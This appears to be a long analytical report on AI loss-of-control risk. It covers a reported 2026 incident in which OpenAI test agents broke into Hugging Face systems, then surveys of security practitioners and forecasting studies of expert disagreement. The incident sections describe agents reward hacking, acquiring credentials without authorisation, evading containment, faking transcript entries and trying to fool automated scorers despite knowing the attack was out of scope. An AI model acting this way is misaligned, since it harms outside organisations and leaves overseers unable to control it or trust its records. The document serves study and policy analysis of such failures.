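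A better-designed test would have given the agents less reason to attack, but it would not have removed a tendency that their training had sometimes rewarded. OpenAI calls the behaviour "reward hacking", which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got full marks. Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a site that had no way to set it, so it took control of the machine and changed the time directly. This kind of probing became more common during one training run. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report described the company as concluding that the failure was one of alignment as much as of security.

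### What the agents wrote about their motives

Wijk and colleagues could study motive more directly than an intelligence analyst usually can, because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, the working text a model produces before it acts. (When they report that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, they are mostly relying on this text.)

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They did not submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had not used the intended flaw. They spent days looking for a way to make a cheat look legitimate, and some hoped that Hugging Face held records that would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could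 have passed by submitting the flag they already had.

The researchers had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most gave more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
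| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| To reset the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to learn about the scorer in about 60% of cases and to find solutions in roughly 30%. OpenAI's report instead describes agents that tried to cheat by finding the answers online. The two motives overlap, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The difference matters because stolen answers help an agent pass only one test, while knowing how cheating is detected would also be useful in later tests.

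In the transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and the researchers found none that thought it was allowed, which contradicts Fortune's claim that the AI didn't know it was hacking. One agent acknowledged this and continued anyway, writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data because that would be social engineering, although the agent proposing it was working from a hacked server. No agent alerted a human, and only three to six considered it.

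The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all small and obvious tests. The agents wrote about fooling the automated scorer and getting past automated security checks, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result. Simple score-chasing doesn't explain this. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". Many of the volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, so they had little to lose. OpenAI had also trained its models to collaborate, but nobody had given them the shared aim that hundreds of agents were pursuing by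 11 July.

The evidence supports the first reading's claim that the agents knowingly went beyond their limits, and largely supports the second's claim that they did so to pass a test. People who offer the second reading as reassurance forget that Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about a machine that wins on points but sacrifices what its owners want. The evidence gives much less support to Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a machine hides its real goal until it is strong enough to win, because these agents wrote their plans where OpenAI could read them.

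It is less clear whether the agents were rogue in the strict sense. They evaded the controls meant to contain them and pursued a goal, fooling the scorer, that OpenAI had not authorised. But the transcripts show little resistance once people stepped in. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, some of those still running noted that their credentials no longer worked and waited. OpenAI regained control, so the case does not meet the international report's 2026 definition of loss of control. The failure was also partly passive, since staff had seen the agents misbehaving in June and let them continue.

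The attack is equally hard to place on the warning scale that the Institute for Security and Technology had published in February. It combined deception, unauthorised acquisition of resources and competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and three indicators in one case can count towards level 4. But it happened in a research test, and behaviour seen only in research belongs at level 1.

The METR and Redwood investigation has serious limits, which the investigators describe at length. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. They could not run the main model themselves. They were not asked whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of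 the two models in the attack, to analyse most of them. Its analyses contained mistakes and tended to reflect the agents' point of view. One failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously.

### What security specialists made of it

Cybersecurity specialists could discuss the attack without settling the motive. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, focused on gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. RAND Europe had warned a year earlier that AI companies had no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. OpenAI's on-call staff faced that problem on 27 June, when they had an alert and a correct explanation of its source, but apparently no rule requiring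 them to stop the test.

OpenAI called the attack the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". However, the main security lesson it drew was about human attackers, who it expects will copy the method soon. It advises other organisations to use several independent controls, so that an intruder has to defeat them all.

That is sound advice, but it works less well against large numbers of agents. In a hypothetical case, three independent controls each stop 90% of attempts, so together they let through one in 1,000. If 10,000 agents each tried once, about ten would succeed, and if the agents shared a message board, the rest could copy them. OpenAI's controls were not independent, because so many of its agents could reach the same server.

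According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected that the companies had staged the incidents to show off their products. Companies do benefit when people think their models are powerful. But Hugging Face reported the attack before anyone had publicly connected it with OpenAI, and OpenAI then stopped all work on the model mainly responsible. AISI, which has no product to sell, also had a similar incident.

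Lowenstein Sandler's lawyers wrote that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but showed that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". That was fair at the time, and AISI's report soon added a third disclosure. METR had also recorded 44 earlier cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, such as defying users, escaping from tests and inventing results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Most were presumably much less serious.

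Anthropic's review shows that a company can have a clean record because it hasn't checked for incidents. The earliest case in the review had gone unnoticed since April, and Anthropic found it only because it started looking after a competitor's announcement. In 2024 Dark Reading's contributor had complained of an "extreme lack of evidence" for the danger. The complaint was reasonable then, but some evidence may have been missing because nobody was checking.

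The incidents also fell into a gap in the British plan for AI regulation that Lord Clement-Jones had identified in January. The plan was to regulate most AI at the point of use, but all three organisations were still testing the agents when the incidents happened.

### MI5's second warning

Sir Ken McCallum returned to the subject in his annual threat update on 13 October 2026. As in 2025, he discussed AI last, after hostile states and terrorism, according to LBC's *In this new world, we should expect to be tested* (2026). MI5's cases involving hostile states had quadrupled in a decade, and the service was devoting more of its resources to them than at any time in the Cold War. On AI, he began with misuse by adversaries. Terrorists had tried to use it to improve their reconnaissance and attacks, and he attached "greatest weight" to the possibility that it might help somebody make a biological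 weapon.

He then turned to the potential risks "posed by AI itself", which he said specialists call "the alignment problem". LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes him as saying that human history offers "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are". He called this "genuinely novel" and said it deserved the serious attention it was getting, including in MI5.

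In 2025 he had spoken of AI systems that might evade human control and might never "mean" any harm. By 2026 he was speaking of an "actor", a word security services normally use for a state, group or person. He still gave no probability or date.

In 2025 the head of MI5 mentioned Hollywood to make clear what he was not predicting. The passages that LBC and Rediff quote from his 2026 speech contain no film comparison, but he again guarded against the suspicion of hype. "I'm not easy to alarm, and neither is my organisation," he said, according to Rediff's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026).

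The most practical news in the speech was a new AI Threat Assessment Centre, based at MI5. It will work with the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps defend British networks, and its assessments should "separate the bluster from the realities". The centre gives Britain a named body to assess AI threats. Clarke and Eddy would have counted that as progress, since one of their signs of an ignored warning is that nobody is responsible for the problem. The centre's partners mostly deal with criminals and hackers, so it may focus mostly on people misusing AI.

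If the centre assesses rogue AI, it will need unfamiliar sources. It can learn what people intend from informers and intercepted messages, but the best evidence about the July attack was in OpenAI's records, which outside researchers saw by invitation.

McCallum's short definition of the alignment problem could also misdirect the centre, because misalignment doesn't require an AI that can out-think people, though such an AI would make the problem much worse. The agents that broke into Hugging Face misunderstood how their test worked and spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. They got in because there were hundreds of them, they kept trying, and nobody at OpenAI stopped them.

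## What national security practitioners say about AI risk in surveys

McCallum's speeches give the view of a single British agency head. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, which had published the warning scale in February, released a survey of 111 American security practitioners. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI and the Future of National Security* that they knew of no earlier public data on how this community as a whole sees AI.

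### Who answered

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the researchers collected answers from 111 people, whom they recruited through 350 invitations to their professional networks and through earlier respondents' referrals. Of these respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, and they included former under secretaries and retired generals. Among those with government experience, 47% had served in the Defense Department and 21%, or about 20 people, in an intelligence agency. The survey had more than 70 questions, took 30 to 50 minutes and paid $150. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have felt some pressure to sound responsible.

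The researchers used a convenience sample, surveying the people they could reach. Some 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way. Security professionals who never think about AI were unlikely to be invited and had little reason to spend most of an hour on the questions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important issue. The results are best read as the opinions of American security professionals who already work on AI. Those opinions still matter because such people write many of the policies.

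The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, supported the survey. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announced the project in October 2025, before anyone had answered the survey. In that announcement, *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that policy had to match "the scale of the risks ahead". A funder with a strong opinion can influence which questions researchers ask and which results they publicise. But IST says that its supporters don't determine its conclusions, and the respondents did not put loss of control first.

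### What they feared most

When respondents ranked the top three threats from AI to US national security, 72% included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next with 51%, followed by security flaws in AI systems and the gradual ceding of human agency to AI, with 39% each.

Ceding agency means losing control passively. One respondent described it as "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI" and worried about which human skills would waste away. McCallum's speeches also put the threat from hostile people before the threat from AI itself.

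The respondents' main worry about military uses of AI was that it would accelerate decisions beyond human command. Some 62% put this among their top three concerns, ahead of fully autonomous lethal weapons. General Hartinger reportedly had the same worry at NORAD. Nearly everyone (96%) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but only 56% wanted to prohibit lethal autonomy without human authorisation. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't prohibit it.

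Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, began its report on the survey with the two gaps in defence that respondents cited most: slow responses to AI-driven threats and inadequate legal frameworks. The report mentioned loss of control only as one of several things that poor basic security could cause.

### A high chance of losing control and a low chance of extinction

The respondents' probabilities look contradictory at first.

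| Event | Deadline | How people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | Typed a number | Median 33%; middle half 15% to 75% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | Chose a range | 26% gave at least a 10% chance |
| AI causes human extinction | Within 50 years | Chose a range | Most gave less than 1% |

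These answers are compatible because an AI can escape control without killing anyone. For example, a respondent might put loss of control at 33%, the catastrophe at 3% and extinction at 0.5%. If every such catastrophe began with a loss of control, this person would expect about one loss of control in 11 to kill 10 million people, and one such catastrophe in six to kill everyone. The true share of losses of control that kill 10 million people would be lower, because terrorists could also cause a catastrophe with an AI that obeyed them, and because the catastrophe has until 2050 to happen.

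Other experts' estimates also fall steeply as the harm gets worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts by a panel of AI experts, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the median was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if rapidly.

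It is unclear what respondents understood "outside human control" to mean. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use the phrase without further conditions, but the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds "with no way to regain it". The report's appendices don't include the questionnaire, so readers can't check which version respondents saw.

On the looser reading, the attack on Hugging Face would probably count, since OpenAI's agents spent days doing things nobody had authorised. Someone could put the chance of that sort of event at 75% without much worry. On the stricter reading, a one-in-three chance within ten years is alarming even if few people die, because humanity might end up like the well-kept horses and dogs in Butler's letter. The answers clustered towards the high and low ends, perhaps partly because people read the question differently.

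The format may also have widened the gap between the two results. A list that includes ranges below 1% reminds people they can give a very small answer, while people who type a number tend to choose a round one such as 10 or 50. Some respondents also had trouble with probabilities. On the questions about when advanced AI would arrive, 17 people gave forecasts in an impossible order, such as a 50% chance by an earlier year than their 10% chance. The researchers kept only these people's middle estimates.

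The institute's publicity made the result sound stronger than it was. The press release states that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", but 33% was the median probability respondents gave, not the share of respondents who expected the scenario. About half gave that figure or less, and a person who answers 33% thinks the event probably won't happen. British and American intelligence analysts would both call it "unlikely". Yet *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that the lead author described respondents at the launch as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years.

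Most of the practitioners surveyed take loss of control of AI seriously, and 87% put its probability at 10% or higher. Most might still reject a high estimate for extinction.

### The 61 percent

The most quoted result is that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Respondents were asked for the highest risk of catastrophe that society should tolerate in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Some 35% set the limit below 1%, 26% set it at 5% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to set one.

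Only 56 people gave concrete answers both to this question and to the one about the chance of a catastrophe. Of these, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 in the same range, and 22 in a lower one. The 61% is the first two groups combined, which is 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. If the other 55 had all answered, the share could have been anywhere from 31% to 80%. The executive summary says that the figure covers only those who answered both questions, but the press release leaves this out.

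Even "at or above" slightly overstates the result. Someone who estimates the risk at 2% and would accept 4% is below their limit, but the researchers count the two answers as equal because both fall between 1% and 5%. Only the 25 people (45%) whose estimate fell in a higher range than their limit clearly exceeded it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that "most" believe the risk already exceeds their threshold, and they repeat the mistake in an appendix heading.

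A person's estimate can also exceed the risk they would accept without being especially pessimistic. Anyone who would accept only a risk below 1% exceeds their limit by estimating 1%. A limit that low is reasonable when the event would kill 10 million people, but it means the result reflects strict limits as well as high estimates.

Few respondents wanted to stop AI development. When asked to choose between speed and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Only 12% strongly prioritised safety.

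### What respondents did not yet know

The survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. The lead author said in the press release that the recent incidents "all happened after the survey closed", but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Anthropic's earliest case dated from April. The public didn't yet know about any of these incidents, so hardly any respondent could have taken them into account.

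She was sure the incidents would have influenced the results. They could have done so in either direction. People who doubted that an AI agent would attack real systems had a reason to change their minds, while people who expected an escape to be permanent learned that OpenAI had regained control.

Forty-two respondents, mostly cybersecurity specialists, were asked how confident they were that operators could regain control of an AI that exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace, a situation close to what happened in July. Nobody was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and 48% said that it depended entirely on implementation. (The published figures add up to 102%.) The July attack supports the last answer, since one shared server had connected agents that were supposed to be isolated.

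The whole sample was also divided over whether reliable warning signs would come before a system resembling AGI. About 39% were confident they would, another 5% were very confident, and 39% were sceptical. Schneier had counted on such warnings in 2023. Several respondents complained instead that there was no framework for acting on a warning if one came, which is much like the position OpenAI was in on 27 June.

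### How other groups answer

Few questions in other surveys are directly comparable. The closest match is on which threats matter most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a multi-round study of 272 international AI experts. When these experts named their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks also came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

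The two groups therefore agree on the leading threat, but the gap between 72% and 26.8% doesn't show that security practitioners worry more about misuse. The AI experts chose from 24 risks, so only 12.5% of them would pick the average risk. The practitioners probably had a much shorter list, since four options accounted for about two-thirds of their choices. They were also judging threats to one country.

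AI researchers appear far more worried about extinction than the security practitioners, most of whom put the risk below 1%. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, 1,580 researchers gave a median of 10% and an average of about 18%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. But AI Impacts asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and Portfolio mentions no deadline for that question, whereas the practitioners considered only extinction within 50 years. A researcher who thought disempowerment much more likely than extinction could answer 10% to the AI Impacts question and less than 1% to the practitioners' question.

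The AI Impacts survey also had a response rate of only 10%, and it collected the answers published in September 2026 in December 2024. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how an earlier round framed the extinction question.

The two groups' forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive are also hard to compare. The practitioners' median for AGI was 2032, and the researchers' median for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2042. The researchers' definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a higher bar than matching human knowledge and intelligence. When AI Impacts asked researchers when every occupation could be automated, their median was 2098. Since the wording of the question can shift one group's answer by 56 years, a ten-year difference between the two groups is weak evidence that they disagree.

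The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a better comparison for estimates of catastrophe, because its members answered during the same weeks and about the same year, 2050. It isn't fully independent, since two of the security survey's four authors work at the institute. The panel was also asked about the death of a tenth of humanity, which is about 80 times the 10 million deaths in the practitioners' question, so practitioners who saw the danger in the same way should have given higher probabilities. About 40% of the practitioners gave at least 5%, and most of the lower estimates were between 1% and 5%, according to the report. These figures don't suggest that a career in security makes people more alarmed than AI experts are.

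There is no closely comparable survey of ordinary cybersecurity workers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a February 2026 survey of more than 1,500 security leaders, 96% of whom agreed that AI makes defenders faster. That supports what the practitioners said about speed, but it isn't evidence about whether AI might escape control.

One poll, by the publication Cybernews, did follow the July incidents. It questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most saw the main dangers in how people might use AI and how its spread would affect society. About 64% nonetheless found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe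 the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Cybernews and the Institute for Security and Technology asked different people different questions, so comparing their results can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind. The institute could find out by asking its 111 respondents the same questions again.

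## Why expert communities disagree about rogue AI

Security practitioners disagree about rogue AI with each other as well as with AI researchers. In a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, practitioners estimated the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of their answers ran from 15% to 75%. In the survey's foreword, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, and Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, write that the people closest to the technology can't agree on whether a loss of control "would even be visible before it mattered".

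The survey describes what practitioners believe but doesn't test why they disagree. The best evidence on the causes comes from studies of forecasters and AI researchers, and applying it to generals or intelligence officers takes some guesswork.

### The forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, some were experts in these subjects and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Superforecasters are the group in this research most like intelligence analysts. Their name comes from tournaments on world politics that IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research funder, began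 sponsoring in 2011.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Participants had four months to argue and a reward for being persuasive, but neither group changed the other's views much. The extinction figures also appear in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024).

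Who took part may explain some of the gap. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

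| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology, and they were about equally accurate overall. The institute found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the experts' smaller error on AI doesn't show that they are more likely to be right about extinction.

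Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rule of predicting no change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events. It did badly on questions about AI, which counts against doubts about rogue AI that rest on the world usually changing slowly.

### Eight weeks of argument

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, criticised the tournament in *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten. He thought many participants had seen hardly any of the arguments about AI before, and that a few months was too little time to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this idea in a second study in April and May 2023. It published the study in 2024 and summarised it in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

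The study recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for it. The sceptics read background material and questioned specialists. Everyone debated online, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

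The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
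| AI has some very bad outcome within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small change in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the response of governments and the public. One halved an estimate of 60%, partly because leading figures had just signed a public statement, apparently the extinction warning of 30 May 2023. The statement reassured this participant that somebody would act.

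Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. In a final survey, each side gave a fair summary of the other's best arguments. A reader of the institute's post noticed, however, that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that human survival requires many things to go right.

The omission may matter, because the two sides used the same kind of argument but disagreed about whether disaster or survival is the outcome that needs explaining. Sceptics said that extinction requires many things to go wrong. If it takes ten independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the total probability is about 0.1%. If survival instead depends on ten independent safeguards, each with a 97.5% chance of holding, the chance that at least one fails is about 22%. These figures are invented, but the results are close to the two groups' medians, and neither calculation uses an extreme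 estimate for any single step.

The groups' disagreement wasn't mainly about the next few years. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 questions that could be settled by 2030 and might change people's minds, and the groups forecast the answers to the best ones. Learning the answer to one of the strongest would be expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair by 1.2 points.

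An illustration from the study shows why the effect is so small. A concerned participant puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that evaluators will find an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. That finding would raise her estimate to 28%, and its absence would lower it to 15.7%:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%

This would be one of the more informative questions for her group, but it would still leave her far from any sceptic.

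A sceptic who puts the risk from rogue AI at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of one day raising that estimate to 1%. If the chance were 20%, today's estimate would already have to be at least 0.2%. Even an open-minded person with a very low estimate should therefore expect most discussions to leave it almost unchanged.

The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or an AI visibly seeking power. Both groups thought it would be very informative if people they respected changed their minds, which can keep a whole group from changing its view while everyone waits for someone else to do so first.

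The institute concluded that much of the disagreement came from broader views of the world. Sceptics assumed that large changes are usually slow. Concerned participants argued that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as humans were to large mammals on most continents. Both are reasonable uses of history, but neither fits AI very well, because no earlier technology could make plans of its own, and nobody designed early humans or could retrain them.

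Experts in other fields show this stubbornness too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars in those fields who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

The two groups may also disagree less about policy than about how likely a catastrophe is. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity than to a 25% chance.

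### What events since 2023 have changed

The most promising question for both sides was whether METR or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. METR's researchers studied the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents acquired credentials and servers that nobody had authorised them to use. That is the sort of real-world demonstration the sceptics had asked for. But when Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the agents waited, so the attack is poor evidence that AI can avoid shutdown.

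Whether what the July agents did comes close to settling the question depends on the wording. A reader commenting on a post by the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI would only need to start new copies when somebody turned one off, or would have to break into secure private computing clusters, which would take a team of human engineers. The agents arguably came closer to the second, harder condition than to the first.

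The institute had also warned that people might interpret the same result differently. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous will imagine a machine defying governments, while someone who doesn't will expect a case that only technically meets the definition. People disagreed in much the same way over whether OpenAI's agents were rogue or just trying to get a high score.

New evidence can widen a disagreement between people who interpret it the same way. Suppose a sceptic and a concerned person both consider an incident five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Each should then multiply their odds of catastrophe by five, which raises the sceptic's probability from 0.12% to 0.6% and the concerned person's from 20% to 56%. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 55.

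The sceptics' most alarming scenario, a pair of AI disasters with large and growing numbers of deaths, has not happened. Participants who lowered their estimates had expected useful regulation in Europe and the United States, but President Trump has since revoked Biden's order, which should make the concerned group more worried than it was in 2023. The olympiad result probably matters less than its publicity suggested, since most questions about AI's general progress did little to separate the groups. Nobody appears to have asked the 22 participants for new estimates since July.

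### What researchers have measured among security professionals

People give at least seven explanations for why experts disagree about rogue AI. In October 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer* described research on security professionals' views as limited. The institute's survey is directly relevant to only some of these explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence from security professionals | Where the rest comes from |
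|---|---|---|
| Methods built around a human adversary | How they rank threats, but not whether their methods cause it | Official guidance and assessments |
| A demand for observed cases | None that separates cases from arguments | Superforecasters |
| Short planning periods | When they expect AGI | Official guidance |
| Different meanings of key terms | None | The wording of surveys |
| Unfamiliarity with the arguments | Experience of AI policy, which is a different thing | AI researchers |
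| Institutional interest | Opinions about the AI industry's influence | AI researchers and funding records |
| Embarrassment | None | Campaigners and public speeches |

### Human adversaries and observed cases

Analysts trained to look for capability and intent can easily overlook a machine that could cause harm without intending to. The American threat assessment of 2025, for example, has chapters on hostile countries and groups. Practitioners also ranked adversarial misuse first among the threats from AI.

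That ranking is weaker support than it seems, because AI experts who have never written a threat assessment also put weapons and cyberattacks first. Security people also consider threats that involve no enemy. Practitioners who answered the survey's questions on nuclear weapons feared an accident more than a hostile act. In a July 2026 paper on AI and security, the security engineer Eric Rescorla wrote that AI systems can "misbehave badly" even without an adversary, though much of his summary is about attackers (Rescorla, 2026).

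The methods are also adaptable. British guidance has a separate procedure for accidents, and researchers have applied the British approach to AI in Australia. They asked 64 experts to assess five threats, including an agent that pursues goals its user never gave it, and found current protections inadequate. The adversary explanation therefore explains how agencies organize their documents better than it explains what individual officers believe.

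The explanation that sceptics want observed cases has better support, at least among forecasters. In the 2023 collaboration, sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps but said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their estimates. Kaplan's account of *WarGames* fits this pattern, because officials who knew that their own agencies broke into foreign computers found the threat of intruders easy to believe.

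One reader of the study suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because it was predicting a break with the past. Anyone who does that has to explain in several steps how the break would happen, while the other side can just point out that it never has. Another reader thought this was probably true but defended the sceptics, replying that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade people chosen for good judgement probably isn't good enough. Both are right, which limits what the sceptics' distrust of long arguments can show. That distrust is a good rule for judging a thousand predictions, but following it would also have meant rejecting an accurate warning about the first event of its kind.

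As a comment on the study pointed out, it is also unclear whether concerned people trust long arguments on every subject or only on this one. The study didn't test this. If they trust long arguments only on this subject, they may be making an exception for an idea they like.

The explanation doesn't fit security professionals well, because 87% of the practitioners put the chance of losing control of AI at 10% or higher even before the public knew about the summer's break-ins. They had seen laboratory demonstrations, so they weren't relying on argument alone, but they hadn't waited for an AI to attack a real company.

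### Planning periods and definitions

British officials assess malicious threats over two years and accidents over five, so a danger expected in 2045 falls outside both periods. JASON likewise reassured the Pentagon in 2017 by pointing out that AGI seemed far away.

A belief that AGI is far off does not explain practitioners' views in 2026 well. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 63% of respondents expected systems resembling AGI by 2032 and 80% by 2035, with superintelligence about five years after AGI. Armed forces plan weapons further ahead than that.

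If assessors accepted the practitioners' 33% chance of loss of control over ten years and spread it evenly, the risk would be about 4% a year and nearly 8% over two years. That scores 4 out of 5 for likelihood on the British scale, the same as the hypothetical data theft in the earlier comparison. The score would be lower if most of the risk came late in the decade, but officials would still need another reason to leave loss of control out of a two-year assessment.

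Everyone in the collaboration forecast to 2100, so different planning periods can't explain the gap between the sceptics' 0.12% and the other group's 20%. The groups differed in what they expected to happen by then. Nearly all the forecasters thought AI would be able to outperform people at most mental work, but the sceptics expected humans to stay in charge for another four centuries. Over a thousand years, the two groups' estimates of the chance of some very bad outcome were fairly close.

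Surveys define the risk and ask about it in different ways, which distorts comparisons between them. In the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the researchers changed how they asked. The security survey's phrase "outside human control" was also ambiguous. If 33% of one group and 3% of another fear "rogue AI", the two groups could easily have different events in mind.

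Agreeing on definitions narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it. The collaboration's definition of catastrophe specified the number of survivors, yet the groups' final estimates still differed by a factor of about 170. When the question was instead whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity, the factor fell to 32. Some of the sceptics' doubt was therefore about how hard it would be to kill the last few people, but most of it had other causes.

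### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether AI experts who dismiss the danger know the arguments for taking it seriously. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

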